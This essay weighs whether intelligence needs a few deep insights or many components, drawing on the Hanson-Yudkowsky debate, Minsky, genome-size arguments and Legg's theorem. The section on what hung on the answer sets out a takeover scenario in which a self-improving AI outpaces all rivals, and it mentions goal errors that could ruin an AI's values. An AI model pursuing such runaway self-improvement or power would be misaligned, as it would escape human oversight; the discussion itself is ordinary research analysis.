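# Whether Intelligence Rests on a Few Insights or on Very Many

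## Who said that intelligence might need a thousand insights, and what did they mean?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology and neuroscience disagree about what produces the very wide range of human abilities, from following a conversation to proving a theorem. The few-insights view holds that a small number of deep ideas, perhaps ten, is enough to build a mind as capable as a human's. The many-component view holds that a mind is capable because it has very many parts, none of which accounts for much of its ability. The disagreement is partly about how brains work and partly about how people will build machines that match them.

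People who disagree about how many insights intelligence needs are counting different things. Some count insights, the ideas a designer must have before building a capability. Some count components, the separate working parts of a finished mind, whether or not anyone designed them. Others count the facts, routines and skills a mind has picked up. These make up its content, as opposed to its architecture, the general structure by which it learns and thinks. The argument sometimes shifts to differences between individuals, which is a separate question.

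These counts can differ greatly within a single system. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a large set of simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives through numerical weights and passes on a result. Engineers set the weights by training, which means running the network on a great many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce its errors. The designer may need only a few ideas to set this up, while the trained network may hold billions of weights and a huge store of facts. Suppose two laboratories train the same design, but one uses a hundred times as much compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system). Its network may well score far higher on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a common scoring rule, but nobody could work out from the gap in scores how many ideas the design required.

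### The number one thousand

The figure of a thousand insights comes from a debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The speakers were Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. They had already argued the matter at length in 2008 on their shared blog. In the transcript, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky brings up the number in order to reject it. He had just argued from the small size of the genome that the brain is not a very complicated artefact. He then said that nobody is entitled to claim that people would have to grasp "one thousand different deep major mathematical insights" before they could build a brain.

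His own guess was about ten, though he admitted that this was one of the more intuitive parts of his case. His informal method was to read through *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* to get a sense of what the field does and doesn't understand, and then to read *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which contains an insight into the nature of causality. He then asked how many more insights of that size would close the gap, and answered, "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either."

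Pearl showed how a machine can reason about uncertain causes and effects using a network in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion possible combinations, and a machine that stored a separate probability for each would be useless in practice. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough, because each variable needs at most eight, one for each possible setting of the variables it depends on. The same idea works for diagnosing a disease and for finding the fault in an engine. So by insights of Pearl's size, Yudkowsky meant ideas that are short to state, very general, and in some cases able to improve efficiency by many orders of magnitude.

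Yudkowsky's guess was ten *more* insights, on top of Pearl's and everything else the field already had in 2011, so it is not an estimate of how many ideas a mind takes in total. He also gave no rule for deciding whether Pearl's book contains one insight or six. An informed reader's sense of where the gaps lie is worth something, but a person who does not yet understand a subject is badly placed to count the ideas missing from it. Yudkowsky came close to this point himself later in the evening. He said that the problem feels very hard because nobody knows how to build a mind, but that nobody knows how hard it will be once it is no longer confusing. That is as good a reason to distrust the figure of ten as the figure of a thousand.

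Yudkowsky also gave a lower number, "one or two", but he was answering a different question, so this did not revise his figure of ten. Hanson had argued that a machine that starts out knowing almost nothing could overtake the rest of the world only if a whole collection of powerful architectural improvements were available to it. Yudkowsky replied that one or two would do. He was counting the advantages over existing minds that would be enough to win, not the ideas a designer needs to build a mind. His model was the rise of humans, who with one new architecture began to produce in hours the sort of content that had taken natural selection millions of years.

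### New York City

Hanson said that the brain is powerful in the way New York City is powerful, because there is so much in it. He predicted that if planners listed New York's faults, such as misplaced roads and badly laid out subways, and then built a better-designed city on an empty patch of desert, few people would come. Design matters, in his view, but one city is better than another mostly because lots of people there are doing lots of specific things. Similarly, he thought a mind is good mostly because it holds many useful facts, routines and strategies. He did not defend the figure of a thousand insights. He granted that architectural insights exist, but denied that they add up to enough to make a mind grow vastly more powerful.

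Yudkowsky pointed to his own head and spoke of the algorithm inside it. Hanson objected that there were millions of algorithms in there, and that programmers were slowly adding the same kinds of thing to laptops. A little later he conceded that a head filled with much more "stuff" could be far more powerful. He said he would call most of that stuff content, even if Yudkowsky preferred to call it architecture, because an architecture made of "a million little pieces" is more or less content anyway.

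Neither man thought intelligence needed a thousand deep insights. Yudkowsky thought that about ten were missing. Hanson thought that a few architectural ideas mattered somewhat, but that most of the power lay in an enormous number of small pieces, none of them deep. The millions he spoke of included both components and learned items, which he saw no need to separate. Even in the debate, Yudkowsky spoke as though pieces and insights were much the same thing. Towards the end he asked why anyone should expect the power of human intelligence to come from "a thousand pieces, or a thousand different required insights". Hanson defended the claim about pieces by appealing to what economists have learned about innovation and to older AI researchers' impression that new architectures mostly rearrange old ones.

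But if whatever comes in a million pieces counts as content, as in Hanson's usage, then architecture can never have many parts, and the claim that content matters more becomes partly true by definition. If the brain has thousands of inborn circuits, such as one for recognising faces, Hanson's usage might make them all content, while the definition given above makes them components of the architecture, since nobody learns them. The difference matters in practice because a machine that learns well could pick up learned content by reading and practice, but someone would have to supply the inborn circuits or find a process that produces them.

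For Hanson's argument to work, Yudkowsky said, a mind must need a great deal of content, and there must also be no master trick for learning or producing that content. One candidate he offered for such a trick was Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, though he conceded that no machine could carry it out in full and that a mind would need to approximate it. Another was science, since chemists and biologists use the same experimental method and developed their specialised skills quickly once they had it.

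A few days later, Hanson discussed the example of science in a blog post on Overcoming Bias, *Debating Yudkowsky*. He wrote that science needed a large enough community of people in communication with one another, that people had probably tried similar things before on too small a scale, and that science involved no change in the architecture of the brain. He seems right about the brain, but if a method that people teach one another can speed up the growth of knowledge so much, then a single idea can have very large effects without being built into the architecture. Hanson could answer that the scale of the community caused the speedup, and the example alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

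Hanson observed that a firm's employees are useful because each has learned a particular job, not just because they are generally clever. Yudkowsky replied that the firm first had to find some very smart people, and guessed that it would slip in the rankings if it tried to teach the same jobs to people with IQs thirty points lower. Earlier in the debate, in answer to the comparison with New York, he had said that everyone we meet as an ally or competitor has essentially the same architecture. If he is right, comparing healthy adults can't show how important architecture is, because it hardly varies among them. For example, an experienced trader outperforming a novice is no evidence that architecture is unimportant.

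Yudkowsky's own comparison was with a car, a machine with a design and a function, rather than something spread out like a city. In his closing remarks he added that the body has one big heart, not a hundred little ones, and that human intelligence looks to him like a set of major systems that do particular tasks and cooperate. These are claims about components, which he thought were few and large. He also thought that few insights were missing, but that does not imply that there are few components, and Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of the evening moving between the two claims.

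### Minsky's society

The many-component view is much older than the debate. Its best-known statement is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the prologue, Minsky set out to show that one can build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents.

In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) traced the idea to a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. It had a camera and a mechanical hand, and its task was to copy structures made of children's building blocks. To get it to work, they had to write programs for moving, seeing and grasping, and then hundreds of other small programs. No single method of vision worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the image alone,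 and also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. Minsky later said that this experience, more than anything he had learned about psychology, led him to think of the mind as a society. An agent in his sense is about the size of a small subroutine in a computer program, and he wrote of thousands of specialised subsystems in the brain.

This is a claim about components, and Minsky's components include learned ones, since he held that each mind is the product of genetic evolution, human culture and personal experience. It is much less clear how many insights it would take to build such a society. Singh describes the kinds of agent that Minsky proposed, and the list is not very long. The most common kind, the K-line, switches on a set of other agents, typically those that helped to solve a similar problem in the past. A designer would have to think of the K-line only once,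 even though a mind might contain a million of them. A difference-engine compares the present situation with a goal and calls up methods for reducing the difference. A censor blocks a line of thought that tends to lead to trouble.

Minsky would probably have disagreed that a dozen such ideas are enough. He thought that agents differ in how they represent things and draw inferences, and that there is no single way to build even a difference-engine, because there is no single way to compare different representations. But he did not say how many ideas are required. Singh noted in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the theory, so nobody had found out by building it whether Minsky's kinds of agent were enough or whether hundreds more were needed.

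Near the end of the book, Minsky wrote, "The trick is that there is no trick," and Marcus and Davis (2021) open their own case against simple theories of intelligence with that line in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*. They argue that any theory that reduces intelligence to one principle, or to a single "master algorithm", is bound to fail, and that even small tasks use more than one mechanism. For example, Gary Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker had concluded from children's mistakes with English verbs that speakers form regular past tenses (walk, walked) by a rule and produce irregular ones (sing, sang) from a network of associations.

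If that is correct, it counts against the idea that the mind is uniform. It has little bearing on Yudkowsky's guess, because he had also ruled out a single insight, and both mechanisms for the past tense could recur throughout the rest of the mind. Marcus and Davis offer eleven clues for designing better AI, including compositionality (building larger thoughts out of smaller ones) and an understanding of cause and effect. They do not present the eleven as a full list of what is missing, but they also do not argue in the article that intelligence needs hundreds of separate ideas.

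### What hung on the answer

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the structure of the mind because it bore on the motion they were debating. The motion was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines improve themselves, would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

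Suppose one team finds a powerful insight into the architecture of thinking and builds an AI that embodies it. That AI might then search for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, rebuild itself around the next one, and continue until it could learn more within weeks than the rest of the world knows. Every step depends on single insights being large enough to put one team ahead of everyone else combined. In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson excludes chip speed and programs' ability to edit their own code as sources of this lead, since every competing team would have them too.

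If progress comes in small pieces, the process has trouble getting started. Hanson said that one team may have thirty improvements its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty that it lacks, and because improvements leak in both directions, nobody gets far ahead. When only one improvement matters, one team is much more likely to have it at some moment while the others do not. Yudkowsky pictured a project that keeps perhaps five insights to itself and takes another ten from what everyone else has published.

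A member of the audience pointed out that a single key idea is easier to leak than a vast, well-connected store of knowledge. Hanson replied that it matters whether one team is ever alone in having the crucial idea or knowledge, not how fast it leaks. But the audience member's point has some force, because a team with a large enough body of knowledge might keep its lead for years even if there were no deep insights to find.

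Hanson also granted that a sudden jump could happen without any insight into intelligence. Engineers might one day scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. The emulation would not work until the model was right, and it would then have all million pieces of the original mind. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once. He thought this timing relatively unlikely. Still, the possibility means that the number of components in a mind does not by itself determine how abruptly machines might overtake people.

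Kaj Sotala's 2013 summary of the whole exchange, published in the same volume as the transcript of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, gives each man's estimate of the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and Yudkowsky at more than 10%. The audience at Jane Street favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and opposed him by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson remarked that the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such contests.

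Hanson had not changed his mind by September 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He said his view could shift if he saw examples of single large innovations that had made a big difference to a system's performance. Evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and those of other primates could also shift it, and he expected such evidence to influence him in particular.

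## How can insights be counted, and what would each view predict?

People can agree on every fact of an innovation's history and still disagree about whether to count it as one large innovation or many small ones. In a 2018 blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson named nuclear weapons as a historical case in which one big innovation held much of the value. A commenter on the post described the bomb as many small improvements. None of them produced an explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

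People can count almost any invention or discovery as one idea or several. An engineer can list the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, as one idea or a dozen. A biologist can treat natural selection as one idea, or list variation, inheritance and unequal survival separately. Nothing about the invention or discovery settles which count is right, so people can merge or split entries to get the number they want.

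Publications are a conventional unit for counting insights, but counting them doesn't help much. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites figures in which the world's output of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years. Yet he thought it very questionable whether the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If he is right, the number of papers has grown much faster than their contribution.

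### Shares of value instead of a count

A better approach is to look at how total value is spread across contributions. Progress is lumpy, in Hanson's sense, if it arrives in a few large packages rather than many small ones. Measuring lumpiness requires a scale of value, such as test performance or the estimated worth of patents. Each contribution then has a share of the total, and a single figure, the effective number, can summarise how unequal the shares are.

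The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera devised the effective number in the late 1970s to measure how fragmented a country's party system is. A value of 4.14 means the system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 equal-sized parties, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*. The formula, given in Casal Bértoa's *Effective Number of Parties*, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten equal contributions each have a share of 0.1, so the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is ten.

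Suppose one idea accounts for half the value in a field, and 500 others account for a thousandth each. A plain count gives 501 contributions. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares instead gives about 4, because the large share adds 0.25 to that sum and the small shares together add only 0.0005.

Dividing the small ideas differently hardly changes the effective number. Splitting each of them into ten raises the count to 5,001 but leaves the effective number at about 4. Merging them in groups of ten cuts the count to 51 and gives an effective number of 3.9. But splitting the one large idea into five equal parts raises the effective number from about 4 to about 20, so anyone who uses this measure has to defend how they divided the largest contributions.

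An effective number of 4 also doesn't mean that there are four important ideas. In the example there is only one, and every other idea is 500 times smaller. Trinity College Dublin warns against reading the measure as an actual number of parties, since a value of 3.00 can come from a system with three, eight or 23 parties. *The Effective Number of Parties* (2009), a journal article on the index, adds that it tends to give unrealistically high scores when the largest share is above 50%. It is therefore safer to give the largest share alongside the effective number.

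### Heavy tails

Researchers rarely have a full list of contributions and their values, so they often fit a curve to the ones they have. A common choice for very unequal quantities is the Pareto distribution. Its tail exponent, a, sets how quickly large contributions become rare. Doubling the minimum size divides the number of contributions that reach it by 2 to the power a, which leaves an eighth as many when a is 3 and a little under half as many when a is 1.2.

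For any a above 1, the largest fraction p of the contributions holds a share of the total equal to p to the power (1 − 1/a). To see why, measure sizes in multiples of the smallest contribution. The fraction of contributions larger than x is x to the power −a, and the share of the total value that they hold is x to the power (1 − a). Eliminating x gives the formula. (*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same result with an exponent α, which equals a + 1.)

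The top 1% of contributions hold about 5% of the value when the exponent a is 3, and about 46% when a is 1.2. The rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth holds when a is about 1.16, as *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) notes. US cities fit an exponent of about 1.3, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* calculates that the largest tenth of them house about 60% of the population. Whether something is lumpy depends on the level at which one counts, so Hanson's comparison with New York looks different at the level of cities. Each resident is a tiny part of New York, but New York is a very large part of the urban population.

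Suppose a field has had 1,000 contributions, whose values have a tail exponent of 1.2. The ten most valuable account for 46% of the total value. Yudkowsky could fairly say that ten ideas supplied nearly half of the value, and Hanson could fairly say that the other 990 supplied most of it. They would still need to ask what the ten would produce without the other 990, which might be a mind about half as capable or nothing useful at all.

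The exponent also affects how much to conclude from one striking success. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. This program learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed, and that the same is true of one big research gain. He said two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

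His reply works for someone who already believes that the tail is heavy. Among 1,000 contributions with an exponent of 1.2, the chance that at least one is 300 times the minimum size is about two in three. With an exponent of 3, it is about one in 27,000. A single gain of that size would be strong evidence against an exponent of 3. But someone would have to measure the gain on the same scale as the others, and Yudkowsky's remarks, as Hanson quotes them, include no such measurement.

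Hanson proposed looking at citations instead. He argued that if machine learning research were unusually lumpy, citations should be more unequal there than in other fields, and he expected that they were not. He cited a study which found that the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in most disciplines, once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year. He later added to the post that citations might follow a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case the shape would be the same however lumpy the field was. He thought this unlikely, but his test depends on citations being a good measure of a paper's value.

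Heavy tails also make the effective number unstable. When a is 2 or less, the expected squared size is infinite, so the effective number depends heavily on the largest contribution in the sample. When a is 3, the effective number is more stable, and for 1,000 contributions it is roughly 750. The Pareto curve may itself be the wrong choice. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports that few real quantities follow it over their whole range, and that other lopsided curves fit some of them better.

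### Gains that multiply

Dividing a total into shares makes sense when contributions add up, as revenues from different products do. Many technical improvements multiply instead. If two changes each make a program 12% faster, the second speeds up a program that the first has already made faster.

Twenty speedups of 12% make a program about 9.6 times as fast, and one fivefold speedup combined with ten of 7% makes it about 9.8 times as fast. Someone who saw only the finished program could not tell which history produced it, so a large overall improvement is not evidence for either view without a record of the steps.

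Even with such a record, dividing the credit by ordinary subtraction is misleading, because an improvement's share depends on when it arrives. The fivefold gain accounts for 45% of the total increase if it comes first and takes the speed from 1 to 5, but 89% if it comes last and takes the speed from about 2 to 9.8. Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The fivefold gain is about 70% of the total log increase wherever it comes in the sequence. The effective number calculated from the log shares is about 2 for this history, compared with 20 for the history of equal gains.

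Taking logarithms doesn't settle what to measure, however. Yudkowsky observed that multiplying a chess program's computing power by a given factor adds a roughly constant amount to its Elo rating. (Elo is a scale on which a given gap between two players always means the same chance of winning.) By his figures, a later program called Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and ran on about a fifth of the computing power. One person might describe the software improvement as 500 rating points, while another might describe the same improvement as the factor by which Deep Blue's hardware would have had to grow to gain 500 points, which would sound far more dramatic.

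### Parts that are all required

The logarithmic method assumes that an improvement gives the same percentage gain whatever else is in place. This assumption fails when a system needs all of its parts to work. If ten parts each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all ten work at the same time only 35% of the time.

The best-known economic model of this kind is in Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. In his model, production consists of many tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the product's value that survives that task. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together. Quantity cannot substitute for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

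Kremer used the model to explain how small differences in workers' skill could lead to very large differences in income between countries. The same arithmetic applies to a machine: raising all ten parts from 90% to 99% reliability lifts its success rate from 35% to 90%, even though each part improves by only a tenth.

The value of improving one part depends on the state of the others. If a system needs all ten of its parts and each works half the time, making one perfect raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the other nine are already perfect, the same improvement raises it from 50% to 100%. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that if a complex organ needed ten genes, each present in half the population, the whole organ would come together only 0.1% of the time.

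In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly will not connect a caller to someone 90% similar to him. He was writing about an AI's goals, where he thought that one missing value could ruin nearly everything, and he did not apply the comparison to intelligence. Intelligence seems to allow more partial credit than a phone number does, since a person with a very poor memory for faces can still do algebra. But some parts of a mind may be necessary for almost everything else, and the comparison could apply to those.

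When every part is required, value can't be meaningfully divided into shares. Getting any one digit of a ten-digit phone number wrong makes the call fail, so each digit seems to deserve 100% of the credit. The effective number can't be applied to credit that adds up to 1,000%.

All-required systems can also improve suddenly even when the work behind them has been gradual. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) present a theoretical model in which the qualities of tasks multiply. Firms in the model may switch to machines abruptly, and for several tasks at once, even though the machines improve smoothly.

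The first man-made nuclear chain reaction is an even clearer example of a threshold. Yudkowsky uses it to illustrate what happens when a process feeds on its own output. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago would become able to sustain a reaction somewhere between its 56th and 57th layers. His team held the reaction back with neutron-absorbing rods. In December 1942 they drew one out in small steps, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. After they drew it out another twelve inches, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down. Neither the 57th layer nor the last twelve inches involved a special insight. A sudden jump in what AI can do might therefore come from one large idea or from one more small step past a threshold.

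### Two ways to misread the record

In hindsight, people tend to credit a named inventor. When a machine needs all its parts to work, whoever supplies the last one may get credit for the others too. Textbooks may add to the distortion. Hanson told AI Impacts that academic fields are often reduced to simple essences, while organisms and industry progress through lots of little things. If so, a list of famous ideas will make progress look lumpier than it was. But a historian who read every laboratory notebook could make the opposite mistake by listing hundreds of adjustments that any competent engineer would have found within weeks of hearing the main idea.

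Building a system with many parts also doesn't necessarily take many insights, because a learning process can find the parts itself. In the debate, Yudkowsky said that evolution, "a single, simple algorithm", produced the design of the human brain. Natural selection assembled the brain's components without any insights, but it was extremely slow. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. An engineer who wants a search or training process to find the parts may therefore need several good ideas to make it fast enough.

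### What each view predicts

The table below uses the strong form of the many-component view, which holds that people have to supply the parts. Someone who thinks a learning process can find the parts should expect a mixture, with a few large contributions in the history of the design and many small parts in the finished mind.

Ablation means removing one part of a system to measure how much performance depends on it. Besides the trouble with required parts, ablation can make useful parts look useless if two of them do the same job, because removing either one alone does not lower performance. As for simplification, Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo Zero's performance improved after its makers removed all the human knowledge of Go, as the few-insights view would predict. But training filled the program with new knowledge of the game, so the trained player may not have been simpler even though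 its design was.

| Evidence | Few-insights view | Many-component view | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation records | About ten contributions hold most of the gain, in log terms where gains multiply | Hundreds or thousands of contributions share the gain, and the top ten hold little of it | Histories favour named inventors |
| Ablations | Removing a core idea ruins performance, and removing most other things costs little | Removing any one part costs a little, and the losses mount as more parts go | Required parts each look all-important, and duplicated parts look useless |
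| Progress curves | Long slow stretches with a few large jumps | A fairly steady climb | Thresholds turn small steps into jumps, and growing compute can raise a curve without new ideas |
| Simplification over time | Designers drop special-purpose parts as performance rises | Designs gain parts as performance rises | A simple design can learn a very complicated set of skills |

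## What do the brain, the genome and human evolution suggest?

The human brain's design had to fit into the genome, the complete set of DNA a person inherits, and whatever separates people from other apes had to evolve within a few million years. Yudkowsky argued at Jane Street that both limits are tight and that the brain's design must therefore be fairly simple.

### What fits in a genome

DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each letter can carry two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits (750 megabytes). In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky started from this figure and said that at least 90% of it was junk. He added that about thirty thousand genes have to build the whole body, and that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has only 52 major areas on each side. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows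 Vista, a Microsoft operating system of the time, though it uses its complexity much more effectively.

Some of these numbers are out of date. *Defining the Human Brain Proteome Using Transcriptomics and Antibody-Based Profiling* (Sjöstedt, Fagerberg and colleagues, 2015) identified 571 protein-coding genes that are much more active in the brain than elsewhere and put them at about 3% of the total, which implies roughly 19,000 protein-coding genes, not thirty thousand. The 52 areas come from a numbering of the cortex that anatomists have used since the early twentieth century, and newer maps have well over a hundred areas on each side. Biologists still disagree about how much of the DNA outside the genes does anything useful. But Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the total amount of information, so these corrections don't change it much.

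If a tenth of the genome matters, that tenth holds 75 megabytes. A thousand insights would then have 75 kilobytes each, or about 12,000 words of plain English. Pearl's idea about networks of causes can be stated in far fewer. Even if only 3% of the 75 megabytes concerned the brain, each insight would have 2,250 bytes, or about 375 words. The 3% figure is surely too low, because the brain also relies on many genes that are just as active in other organs.

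The size of the genome does not rule out the possibility that intelligence rests on a thousand insights. DNA does not work like English text, and a gene has an effect only because the cell already contains machinery that responds to it. Nobody knows how many letters of DNA an insight takes. The comparison with Windows Vista doesn't rule out a thousand insights either, since an operating system has thousands of separate parts, and a brain could be much simpler than Vista and still have a great many.

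However, the genome is much too small to specify what an adult has learned. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated how much information it would take to list the brain's connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, each connected to a thousand others. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the full list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if every letter of it described wiring.

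A roundworm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections can inherit its wiring in full. The human genome can't specify every connection in the brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. People instead inherit rules for growing a brain, and experience and chance determine the rest. A short rule, such as connecting every neuron in a grid to its four nearest neighbours, can produce an enormous number of parts. The genome therefore limits how much independent design a brain can inherit, but it doesn't limit the number of parts in the same way.

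Genes may supply more than a general learning method. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. He concludes that much of what animals do comes from inborn programs, though he notes that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

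Inborn structure and learning often work together. Rats have neurons that each become active only when the animal is in a particular place, and these appear the first time a young rat explores outside the nest. The tendency to map places with these neurons is inborn, but the rat has to learn each map. In the terms used so far, the mapping circuit is part of the architecture and the maps are content.

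*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* applies the same idea to artificial networks. The researchers tried to compress a network's weights into a much smaller artificial "genome", from which they could produce a network that performed well without further training. This approach could in principle supply inborn skills without anyone having to think of each one. The researchers give a spider's ability to build a web as an example of specialised inborn knowledge, and they do not expect simple rules for repeating the same module to produce it.

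### Must a powerful learner be complicated?

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a theorem that seems to favour the many-component view. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) considers predictors, which are programs that read the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

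He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n. In symbols, K(p) > n − c, where K(p) is the predictor's complexity and c is a constant that does not depend on n or the predictor. This holds even with unlimited time, memory and data.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a second program that runs p and always outputs the opposite of the binary digit p predicts, so p gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity above n, so p's own complexity must be at least about n.

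The theorem doesn't tell us how many insights a learner needs in an ordinary environment, because it is about predictors that succeed on *every* sequence up to some complexity. In one of those sequences, each term is the opposite of what the predictor guesses, whereas the weather doesn't change to contradict a forecast. Legg also showed that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. One of his examples is a long random string followed only by zeros. A program that always guesses zero predicts every term after the random part correctly, however complex that part is.

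Complexity in Legg's sense also doesn't measure the number of ideas. He describes a predictor that can learn everything up to complexity n and is only slightly more complex than the theorem requires. It runs all programs of length n or less side by side and bases its predictions on those that match the digits so far. To determine when it has waited long enough, it needs one built-in number, the number of those programs that go on producing digits for ever. That number takes up roughly n bits, nearly all of the predictor's length. The method is a single idea, and almost all of the complexity comes from a number that adds no further ideas.

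The limit also allows a predictor the size of a genome to learn a great deal. Seventy-five megabytes is 600 million bits, and Legg's results allow a predictor of about that size to learn every sequence that a program of nearly 600 million bits could generate. His predictor would be far too slow to use. A designer would need further ideas to make it fast, and the theorem doesn't show how many.

### How much has changed since the apes

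Yudkowsky's argument from time starts with a limit on how fast natural selection can add information. If a couple has four children and the population stays the same size, on average two survive to have children. Selecting half of the children provides one bit of information, and selecting two out of sixteen provides three. Yudkowsky put the limit on the order of one bit per generation, though he noted that another argument gives a faster rate.

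He put the split between humans and chimpanzees at five million years ago. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* puts it at around six million, but the difference hardly matters here. At twenty years per generation, five million years is 250,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes.

At that rate, a thousand new insights since the split would have had about 31 bytes each, enough for perhaps five words of English, while ten would have had about 3 kilobytes each. So the slow limit supports Yudkowsky's view, at least for the last step from ape to human. Even at three bits per generation, the total is only about 94 kilobytes.

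But sexual reproduction can bring together useful mutations that arose in different individuals, and selection can then act on many of them at once. In an idealised model, the physicist David MacKay found that a population could gain roughly as many bits per generation as the square root of the genome's size in bits. For a working genome of 600 million bits, that is about 24,500 bits per generation. Over 250,000 generations it comes to about 6 billion bits, ten times the size of the working genome, so this limit is too loose to rule anything out. Real populations surely gain information much more slowly than in MacKay's model, but the strength of the argument from time depends on how strong the case is for that slower rate.

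Yudkowsky also said that chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as people, though some are smaller, and that there had been no time for major new machinery to evolve. In his view human intelligence is "the last layer of icing on the cake". Zador similarly points out that the basic organisation of the neocortex, the largest and most recent part of the cortex, was already in place when the first placental mammals appeared some 100 million years ago. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

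If they are right, only a few insights separate a chimpanzee from a person. That is a much weaker claim than saying a few insights are enough to build a mind, because an engineer who starts from nothing also has to supply what the chimpanzee already has. Vertebrates have had some 500 million years to accumulate it. Even at the slow rate of one bit per generation, with one generation a year, they could have accumulated about 62 megabytes, which is enough to hold a very large number of ideas in the older parts of the brain.

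Zador thought the older parts were the hard ones. He suggested in 2019 that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond that of a mouse, and that AI was still far from the mouse. Since then, language models have learned to write essays and computer programs before anyone has built an artificial mouse. Engineers did not have to follow evolution's order, at least for language. But they could train their models on an enormous amount of human writing, which did not exist when language evolved.

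### A uniform cortex and a varied brain stem

Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex repeats one basic circuit many times with small variations. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex. If one circuit can handle both vision and hearing, a designer who understood it might understand much of the cortex.

Comparing cell types across areas is one way to check how uniform the cortex is. *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad, Close and colleagues, 2023) examines tissue from eight areas of the human cortex, including areas for vision, hearing, movement and more abstract functions. The researchers sorted more than 1.1 million cell nuclei by which genes were active in them, and found the same 24 broad kinds of cell in all eight areas.

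The mix differed a great deal, though. One kind of neuron made up about 3% of the excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire) in one area and about 30% in another. When Jorstad and colleagues sorted the cells more finely, they found 120 to 142 types in each area. The primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes, had several types that they found nowhere else.

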